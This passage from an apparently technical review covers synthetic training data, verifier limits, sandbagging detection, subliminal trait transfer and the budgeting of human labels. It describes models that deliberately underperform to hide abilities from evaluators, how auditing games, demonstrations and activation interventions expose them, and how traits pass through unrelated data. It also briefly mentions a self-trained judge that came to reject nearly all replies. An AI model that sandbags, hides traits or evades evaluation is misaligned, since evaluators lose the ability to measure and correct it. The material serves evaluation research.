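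Selection also reduced collapse when each party's reference images were representative, so the harm came from the narrow references. Combining information from all ten parties, without sharing the images, lowered the FID to 71 on CIFAR-10 and 65 on STL-10. These tests used no language models. They also left the original training images out of the growing pool, so conditions were harsher than they would be for a developer who kept those images.

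A filter for maths solutions is meant to remove wrong answers, but it does damage when it also removes unusual correct methods or whole types of problem. One precaution is to select within each category instead of across the whole dataset. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images of each digit, because otherwise the digits that are easiest to generate would have dominated the training data.

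### When generated data carries outside information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a general condition for when repeated training can add information. Let X stand for whatever determines the right answers, Zₜ for the model after round t, and S for a signal from outside the model, such as a program's test results. Then:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

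I(X; Z) is the mutual information, the number of bits the model contains about X. The last term is the information in the outside signal that the model doesn't already have. Without such a signal, the term is zero, so the model's information about the task can't increase.

A verifier's yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. If a verifier accepts 99% of solutions and the model can't predict which ones will fail, each verdict adds at most 0.08 bits. Once the model can predict every verdict, the verdicts add no information, including about any errors the model and verifier share.

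Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer what a user wanted and decide whether a reply complied. When they repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer replies each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the replies stayed the same. Each criticism looked reasonable on its own, so the drift was hard to notice from within the training loop. They report this from ongoing work and give no figures.

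One recommendation is to keep the judge fixed so that it doesn't drift with the model. This is sensible, but a fixed judge doesn't necessarily add new information. A frozen copy of the original model, for example, can restore something the model has lost during training, but the two together can't contain more information about the task than the original model did.

Li and colleagues also conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when an outside signal is present, which is too strong a claim for elicitation. Mutual information measures what a model contains, but a benchmark score also depends on how the model uses it. Lee and Liang's Qwen3-4B improved after training on solutions it had checked itself, probably because the training made it use abilities it already had. The inequality means that a model can't learn a missing fact from a closed loop, but its score can still rise substantially.

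### What matters when there are only one or two rounds

None of these studies was designed to elicit a hidden ability. In most of the theory, each round estimates the whole model again from the latest data. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and changes it much less, so the model may keep rare knowledge even if the few thousand training examples don't include it.

Random error is also small over a few rounds. With 2,000 examples, the variance calculation gives a loss of 0.05% of the variance after one round and 0.5% after ten. A developer who fine-tunes once on self-generated labels has little reason to worry about this kind of collapse.

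A verifier that makes a systematic mistake can damage the model even in the first round if the model is already more accurate than the verifier, like the estimate that started at 10.2. This is most likely when people or weaker models check the work of a stronger one. But a verifier can recognise correct answers that it couldn't produce, so its effect on the model depends on whether the answers it accepts are correct.

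Some elicitation methods also involve more rounds than they seem to. A single reinforcement learning run can contain hundreds of rounds, one for each update. When weak models teach stronger ones in a chain, each new model can inherit the errors of the one before it. The chess students still improved, because gold labels helped to filter the data at every stage. Before the developer generates any data, a pretrained model may already have learned from text that earlier models wrote.

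After a few rounds of training, a useful test is whether the model can still solve as many problems as before when given many attempts at each. Gemma 3 4B could after Qi and colleagues' three rounds of self-checking on Knights and Knaves puzzles. This is direct evidence that a few rounds needn't destroy rare correct solutions, though it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle.

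## When the source of the data may be withholding ability or passing on hidden traits

Checking training examples one by one works only if bad examples contain something a checker can find. They may not, because a model that underperforms on purpose can write answers that look like a weaker model's, and a model with an unusual trait can pass it on through examples that have nothing to do with the trait. In experiments, a few correct examples from another source usually stopped a model from deliberately underperforming, provided they came from a task on which it was doing so. Hidden traits pass mainly between copies of the same model, so a developer can often avoid them by having a different model write the examples.

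### Why a model's own outputs reproduce its underperformance

Suppose a sandbagging model could solve 80% of a set of problems but solves only 30%. A developer samples an answer to each problem and fine-tunes the model on all of them. For each sampled answer y to a problem x, the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction that makes y more probable, written ∇ log p(y|x). Averaged over the model's own samples, these movements cancel out:

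Σ p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise them all. Apart from random error, the model still solves 30% of the problems after training. A majority vote makes the result worse on problems where the model's most common answer is a deliberate mistake, and asking the model to check its own answers doesn't help if it also withholds its judgement.

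A correct demonstration from elsewhere can break this pattern. Suppose a model has learned to work at full ability in some situations and to imitate a weaker model in others. If it gives each token of a correct solution a probability of 0.9 at full ability and 0.7 when imitating, a 50-token solution is nearly 290,000 times more probable at full ability. One such solution is strong evidence about which behaviour is being trained. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question provides much weaker evidence.

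### Password-locked models

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can measure, such as the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one whenever the password was missing. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B. They judged each elicitation method by how close it brought the model's score without the password to its score with the password.

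On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Many of the good demonstrations came from GPT-4, so the data didn't have to come from people.

Worse demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability, no matter how many the researchers used. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B outperformed it, as strong models trained by weaker ones often do, but many still scored far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result weakens the conclusions that such a test can support.

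Fine-tuning locked models on answers from the weak model they already imitated raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, though it should have had no effect. The rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations. In a separate artificial task, it appeared only in models locked by fine-tuning, not in those locked from the start of training, so it may be a side effect of how researchers add the lock. Models locked from the start also needed two to four times as many good demonstrations to unlock.

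If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise good answers, reinforcement learning may still work. One version sampled 640 answers per round, kept the best 64 and trained on those. If 1% of the answers are correct, about six of the 64 will be correct, or 10%. A model that learned to match this share would produce enough correct answers in the next round to fill the training set. But if none of the 640 answers is correct, the model has no correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code, but did worse on maths, where the models imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution.

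### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked, but an evaluator usually won't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, including two that hid abilities behind a password and three benign ones. A blue team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

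One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many tasks. The other, Oak, held back only on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding hidden text in a computer system. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked honest because Cedar was copying the smaller model's honest mistakes. A deception probe gave Cedar high scores, but the team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

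In the second phase, the team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each model and task it tried, the team trained the model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem. This raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password, and the team identified Cedar correctly. The team ran out of time to try the method on capture-the-flag exercises. When the researchers tried it on those exercises after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of such a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a model was withholding.

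The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training also improved benign models. One benign model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the team's trusted reference model gained 10 on part of another benchmark. Most models rose to nearly 100% in tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves in the demonstration. The team also kept the stage of training that scored highest on the evaluation, which makes small gains look larger than they are.

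These false alarms matter if the goal is to detect sandbagging. They matter less if the goal is only to measure what a model can do, because a benign model that improves was also scoring below its ability, unless the demonstration taught it the answer. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the tasks in question whether or not anyone suspects them of sandbagging.

The effect of a demonstration depends on which task it comes from. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks left its capture-the-flag score unchanged. Oak's result seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from one subject unlocked others, even when each had its own password. This is probably because their demonstrations came from subjects in which the model was already underperforming. When they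 trained it on a subject that hadn't been password-locked, the training wasn't especially effective. Oak was performing normally on the other tasks, so training on them had little underperformance to correct.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. The red team trained both sandbaggers from the same Llama model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to supply a good enough demonstration.

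### Recovering ability without fine-tuning

Some newer methods change a model's activations while it runs and leave its parameters alone. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues had tried adding a fixed vector to the activations, and it failed to recover hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set the activations to a chosen position instead:

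h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

Here h is the activation at one layer, and v is the unit vector pointing from the average activation during sandbagging to the average during honest answers. The formula replaces h's position along v with t*, the average position during honest answers.

In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0, 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Across eleven models, reference-grafting recovered 94–101% of the lost accuracy, as much as fine-tuning did.

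The method needs pairs of examples showing the same model behaving honestly and sandbagging, but it doesn't use correct answers. The main experiments used about 40 pairs, though two to five were enough to find the direction. For the password-locked models, the researchers got the honest example in each pair by supplying the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

The pairs can come from an easier subject, since a direction found on school science questions also recovered withheld knowledge of hazardous topics. But the direction depends on what caused the sandbagging, so an evaluator who collects pairs by instructing a model to underperform may find the wrong direction for a model that learned to underperform in training. Le and colleagues also failed to restore coherent output from models that had undergone circuit-breaking, training that diverts the activations again every time the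 model runs.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) try to recover ability a model is withholding by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They measure which heads vary together across 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then switch off the heads that lose the most connections to their group under the incentive to answer wrongly. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more ability than switching off random heads did on average, and accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. But changing the instructions was enough to get honest answers from these models. The method would be more useful if the same heads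 mattered in models with no known condition under which they answer honestly.

Adding random noise to a model's weights may disrupt whatever is holding the ability back, and it needs no honest examples. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game and divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, but it varied too much to distinguish the two cases. Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven of their models. The methods that worked well without fine-tuning all needed a known example of honest behaviour, which is about as hard to get as a good demonstration.

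### What has to be true for fine-tuning to work

Redwood Research breaks the case for fine-tuning into three claims:

1. Coverage: if the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Penalty: underperformance leads to a lower reward or a higher loss.
3. Removal: where the training penalises underperformance, it also removes it.

Training data can, by chance, leave out the tasks on which a model holds back. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. That task has a 50% chance of appearing only in the test. Generated data can increase this risk because developers can most easily generate and check examples for tasks with clear answers, and the model might hold back on other kinds of tasks.

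Poor AI-generated labels mainly weaken the penalty for underperforming. If a labelling model makes random errors on 20% of answers, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but training still favours correct answers. But if the labelling model accepts 80% of correct answers and 90% of the sandbagging model's mistakes, because the mistakes are simpler and look plausible, underperformance earns the higher reward and training strengthens it. The same can happen when the sandbagging model, or a copy of it, supplies the labels.

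Demonstrations from a weak teacher have a similar fault. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the teacher's answers, so training penalises the model for performing worse than the teacher but not for withholding any ability beyond the teacher's. This would explain why even large numbers of Llama 7B demonstrations couldn't fully unlock the models.

Whether training stops a model from withholding ability has to be tested. Training on good demonstrations stopped the password-locked models from doing so, but reinforcement learning did not always work. A model might also behave differently in training and in use, in which case good results in training would be weak evidence of its later behaviour.

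Redwood Research also describes a dilemma for a sandbagging model. Holding back on only a few tasks may produce suspiciously uneven scores, while holding back on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the behaviour. Cedar and Oak show that this dilemma is only partly reassuring. Cedar held back broadly without looking suspicious, though one demonstration was enough to unlock its hidden ability. Oak's narrower sandbagging drew some suspicion, but training on other tasks didn't affect it.

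### Subliminal learning

Data from a willing and capable model can have a different problem. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. They tested preferences for animals as well as harmful tendencies, and the data included number sequences, code and written reasoning. A typical experiment has four steps:

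1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a prompt that says it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers and ask for its favourite animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences per trait. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model broadly matched the original ones, and they found larger effects for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, the student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher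 with a prompted preference for him, it did so in about 78%.

The effect varied widely with the animal, the model and the type of data. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. The effect was weaker but still present when the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences. One-digit numbers transmitted preferences more strongly than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

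The training could also disturb behaviour that nobody was trying to change. The Qwen students' share of valid one-name answers about animals fell from about 99% to 50%, and many of the invalid answers expressed the trait in another form.

### Why the student has to resemble the teacher

The trait passes mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gives it the trait. The teacher's outputs on an unrelated prompt then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

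Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the trait affects the outputs, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose an output equals w₁ + 2w₂, and the trait raises the teacher's w₂ by 0.1. The teacher's output is then 0.2 higher, and a training step with η = 0.1 raises the student's w₁ by 0.02 and its w₂ by 0.04. The student has acquired 40% of the trait, even though the output isn't about the trait. In a different model, the same output might depend on parameters unrelated to the trait.

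The calculation applies to small changes and doesn't show that the movement is large enough to alter behaviour. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been given a prompt, since a prompt doesn't change the parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied prompted teachers in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt's effect on the teacher is close to adding one fixed vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

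The same vector means different things in different models, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them. The vector also helps predict which traits will pass. In four cases where adding it never made the model name the animal, the student didn't learn the preference for that animal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations, such as cats with nine lives and the number nine. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This supports the idea that accidental connections shared by teacher and student carry most of the signal.

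### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Instead of changing every number in a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its scale. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in full fine-tuning.

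*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect grew and then shrank as the LoRA rank increased. For a Qwen model, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Neither passed with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often the student named a wolf, which the untrained model did in 8.9% of its answers.

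| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are ChatGPT" | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A student that named wolves almost every time under one system prompt hardly ever did under another. The figures in the second row barely change with rank, so they probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt more than the training.

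Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA's settings. Blank and colleagues partly support this, since they also saw traits pass only under low-rank training. But they found that students could still learn the teacher's vector under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and less consistently. The calculation above is consistent with this finding, because it does not depend on LoRA. Full fine-tuning may transmit a signal too weak or too scattered to change the student's favourite animal.

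Some of the negative results may also depend on the training settings. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for the best settings for each model and raised Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the target animal to almost 100%. Failing to find the effect with one set of settings is therefore weak evidence that a model, including Ministral, is immune.

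The strongest effects in the original work came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers trained through a service that didn't disclose its fine-tuning method. van der Weijden and colleagues report that this service is no longer available, so outsiders can't check whether it used LoRA. The evidence supports Nief and colleagues' claim for the open models and preferences they tested, but not for every model or trait. Even if the claim holds generally, the problem would still matter in practice because many developers use LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

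### Finding or avoiding hidden traits

Inspecting the data doesn't seem to reveal the hidden trait. In the original study, language models acting as judges couldn't identify it from the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Earlier work traced much of the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect, but finding them requires some idea of which traits to compare. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests methods that estimate how much each token influences the student. Most correctly identified the most influential tokens, but training on the least influential ones sometimes transmitted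 the trait as strongly as training on randomly selected ones. Hadley and Gultepe could detect a trace of the trait in how the data would change the model's parameters, but only when they had created the teacher by adding a vector to its activations.

Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. A developer can't shuffle the steps of a worked solution, but could have an unrelated model rewrite the solution, then recheck the result for mistakes. Having an unrelated model write the examples from the start is simpler, as long as it is good enough at the task. But this rules out self-generated data, where the teacher and student are the same model.

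The conflict is less serious than it looks, because when an unmodified model labels data for an exact copy of itself, Δ is zero and there is no additional trait to pass on. The risk appears when a developer changes the model that writes the data, for example by giving it a persona in the prompt or fine-tuning it for another purpose, and then trains the original on the results. To check for a hidden trait, the developer can train a control on data from the unmodified model and ask both the student and the control questions unrelated to the task. The wolf results suggest asking these questions with the system prompt used in training, because a test with a different one could miss the trait entirely.

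## How much human-labelled data is still needed

A few hundred trusted human labels can improve a mostly generated training set and show roughly how many mistakes it contains, but finding rare faults takes thousands. The number needed also depends on how developers use the labels. They can train on them to correct mistakes that the generated labels repeat, calibrate a verifier by measuring how often its verdicts are wrong, or audit the finished data. An audit is useful only if the auditors can recognise a correct answer.

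### A few good labels or many cheap ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between gold labels, assumed to cost $1 each, and weak labels, assumed to cost $0.10 each. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied weak labels for yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a common-sense question is right. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. In another version, they also put two solved examples in every prompt. The table shows the average accuracy on three tasks with the best division of each budget.

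| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60 | 63 |
| $65 | 100% | 70 | 75 |
| $257 | 90% | 77 | 77 |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82 | 84 |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87 | 88 |

A developer with $65 does better buying 650 weak labels than 65 gold ones, which are too few to train the model well. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. In the mixed regime, at $257, the best purchase is about 135 gold labels and 1,200 weak ones, because by then the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough gold labels to do without weak ones.

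Adding the two examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same budget. The examples' labels came from the weak model, and using gold labels instead made little difference. Mallen and Belrose note that this is consistent with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min and colleagues, 2022).

The dollar thresholds don't carry over to other tasks. The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 gold labels used to train the weak model, which would exceed the largest budget. Better weak labels made the mixed regime less pronounced, and larger students needed fewer gold labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU after training on ten gold-labelled examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

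### Replacing human examples step by step

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) kept the size of each training set fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5, using four fact-checking and four question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. In sets of 5,000, 125 human examples mixed with generated ones reliably gave better results than generated examples alone.

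Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. On one dataset it was more than 17,000, so a human example would be worth buying at up to about 85 times the price of a generated one. On another, it was about 200,000. These estimates come from fitting performance to the curve a₀ + a₁ log x, where x is the number of generated examples. On such a curve, a gain of three points takes 8 times as much data if each doubling adds one point, but 4,096 times as much if each doubling adds a quarter of a point. They therefore interpret the largest estimates as a sign that some gains may be out of reach with generated data alone, rather than as literal amounts.

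Even the fully generated sets depended on human data. Every prompt to GPT-3.5 contained three human examples, and the researchers specified whether each new claim should be true or false. Without that instruction, about 90% of the generated claims were true, compared with 33–60% in the original datasets. A developer with no human data would probably get worse results.

However, the test may exaggerate the value of the 125 human examples, because the test questions came from the same datasets. For example, people tended to ask about the beginning of a text, and a model could score higher by learning this habit without getting better at answering questions.

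The 90% threshold doesn't always hold either. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) also kept training set size fixed, but found that performance declined gradually as the generated share rose.

### When more generated data stops helping

Later experiments confirm that generated data is most useful in small amounts. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), Pecher, Cegin and colleagues trained small models to classify texts in 11 languages. Up to about 100 examples, human and generated data worked equally well for fine-tuning. Beyond that, results kept improving with more human data but levelled off with more generated data. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10 percentage points in languages with less training text and 5 points in English and German. The researchers didn't prompt the generator for variety, and doing so might have delayed the plateau.

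Generated labels can also make a classifier less stable. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on labels from Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, accuracy was within a percentage point of the 93.8% reached with gold labels. On political manifestos, it fell from 83.6% with gold labels to 71.5% with labels from the larger Qwen model. The share of texts that received the same prediction in all five training runs fell from 82% to 30%.

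Lu and Smith explain the plateau by dividing the classifier's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ systematic error in the labels + error from the limited sample

Adding more generated labels reduces only the sampling error. To reduce the systematic error, the researchers replaced some of the generated labels with gold ones. Replacing the labels about which Qwen was least certain left accuracy on the manifestos at 71.1%, while replacing those that changed when Qwen saw different examples in its prompt raised it to 81.6%, so the choice of which labels to replace can matter a great deal. The labelling models were small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer systematic mistakes.

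In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and generated data at more realistic prices. They estimated that a human comparison of two chatbot replies costs $1.30 and a generated one about $0.01, so $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 generated ones. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another model judge the results. On helpfulness, generated data did at least as well as human data with budgets up to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data was still behind at $13,000.

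Training on a small human dataset can also make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to recover. Human data also varied in quality, and models became less helpful after training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing the sources, which seems to contradict the mixed regime. However, they combined both kinds of data in a single run. Mallen and Belrose trained on weak labels first and gold labels last, so the gold labels could correct what the model had learned from the weak ones. Banerjee and colleagues also spent at least 95% of the mixed budget on human data, so they didn't test whether adding 125 human examples to a large generated set helps. Their model judge may favour model-written text, though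 it agreed with two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

### Correct answers in reinforcement learning

A small number of correct answers can help keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen maths model on 1,000 problems with gold answers and 3,000 without. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for the best unsupervised method, which used 45,000 unlabelled problems. Training on the 1,000 gold-labelled problems alone gave about 39.4%, which was also higher than the unsupervised result.

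Adding 3,000 problems with an entropy reward improved the result by only 0.6 points. TraPO instead selects which unlabelled problems to use. For each one, it tracks the share of the model's answers that match the majority vote during training, and keeps the problem if that share changes similarly to the success rate on gold-labelled problems. With 4,000 gold-labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it outperformed training on 45,000 gold-labelled ones. This result needs to be confirmed on models other than Qwen, since Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards are wrong.

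Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which problems are worth giving a gold label. Their training method subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. They calculate these adjusted rewards once with the majority vote as the correct answer and once with the gold label, and use the distance between the two sets to measure the label's value.

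Suppose five of eight answers to the pencil problem are 31 and three are 29, the correct answer. The majority vote rewards the wrong answer, and the distance is about 5.7. If the other three answers were also wrong, the distance would be only 2.8, because a gold label would give every answer the same reward and so reinforce none of them. Gold labels are therefore most valuable on problems where the model gives some correct answers but gives the same wrong answer more often, since on these problems it also has some ability to elicit.

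Choosing problems by this measure gave the largest improvement in their experiments, while training still collapsed with random selection. Calculating the measure requires the gold labels, so in practice the method trains small classifiers to predict which problems to label. With gold labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently did better than majority voting alone and came much closer to the performance of full supervision. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) similarly found in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* that rewards based on correct answers help stabilise training when a model judge supplies the other rewards.

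### Calibrating a verifier

Gold labels can also be used to train a verifier instead of the target model. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a classifier on a few labelled questions to recognise correct reasoning, then uses it to select generated solutions. Trust functions use labelled source data in a similar way.

To calibrate an existing verifier, a developer measures how often it passes correct solutions (a) and wrong ones (b). If it passes a share s of all new candidates, the estimated share of correct candidates is:

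p = (s − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's bias with human-labelled examples and reporting a confidence interval.

Suppose a verifier passes 31% of all candidates, and calibration finds that it passes 80% of correct solutions (a) and 10% of wrong ones (b). The formula implies that 30% of all candidates are correct, and about 77% of those that pass. But if the developer estimated b from 50 wrong solutions, five of which passed, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Even if a is exactly right, the share of correct solutions among those that pass could then be anywhere from 41% to 93%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small, and biased when it differs from the new data.

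The estimate is especially sensitive to error when a and b are close. For Gemma 3 4B's verdicts on Knights and Knaves puzzles, a − b was 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in s would change p by 20 points.

A developer who only wants to know the quality of the accepted solutions should check a sample of them directly. If 77 of 100 are correct, the true share is probably between 68% and 85%. Calibration is more useful when the same verifier will filter many similar batches or the developer wants to combine several judges. On RewardBench, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that 75 labels were enough to calibrate a full panel of judges to a very low error, whereas a panel of only the best five needed more than 300.

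Calibration can't make a model judge useful if its scores barely predict human ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges' scores with workers' ratings. Calibration removed almost all of the average bias, but so did replacing every judge's score with a constant. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, so adding them to a small sample of human ratings could reduce the standard error of the average rating by at most about 4%.

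### What an audit can detect

In an audit, people check a random sample of the finished data. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the probability that n randomly drawn labels contain no mistakes is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. An auditor who finds no mistakes in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If a random sample of 200 labels contains 10 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2.4% to 9%. These limits hardly depend on the size of the dataset, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

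The auditor also needs to read the mistakes, because the count doesn't show whether they are scattered or systematic.

Small random samples usually miss rare faults. If one label in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 300 labels has about a 74% chance of including no faulty ones. A 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of about 3,000. The developer can avoid most of this work by correctly guessing where the faults are. If all the faulty labels are in a category that makes up 2% of the data, then 5% of that category is faulty, and a sample of 60 labels from it gives the same 95% chance. A random sample of the whole dataset is still needed to find faults that nobody has thought of.

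These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. If they notice only half, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. If they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, no sample is large enough. Auditing easier examples instead gives little evidence about the hard ones.

Repeating an audit until the dataset passes also makes the result less reliable. If a dataset has a 1% error rate, there is about a 5% chance that a sample of 300 will be error-free, but a 22% chance of getting at least one error-free sample in five attempts. A developer who corrects the mistakes in one sample should draw a new sample to test the rest of the data and report both results.

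### A simple budget

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labels. The table assumes that a generated label costs $0.01. For a human label, it uses either Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 or a price of $18.50, which assumes that an expert spends ten minutes on each label at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. Audits are priced at the same human rate.

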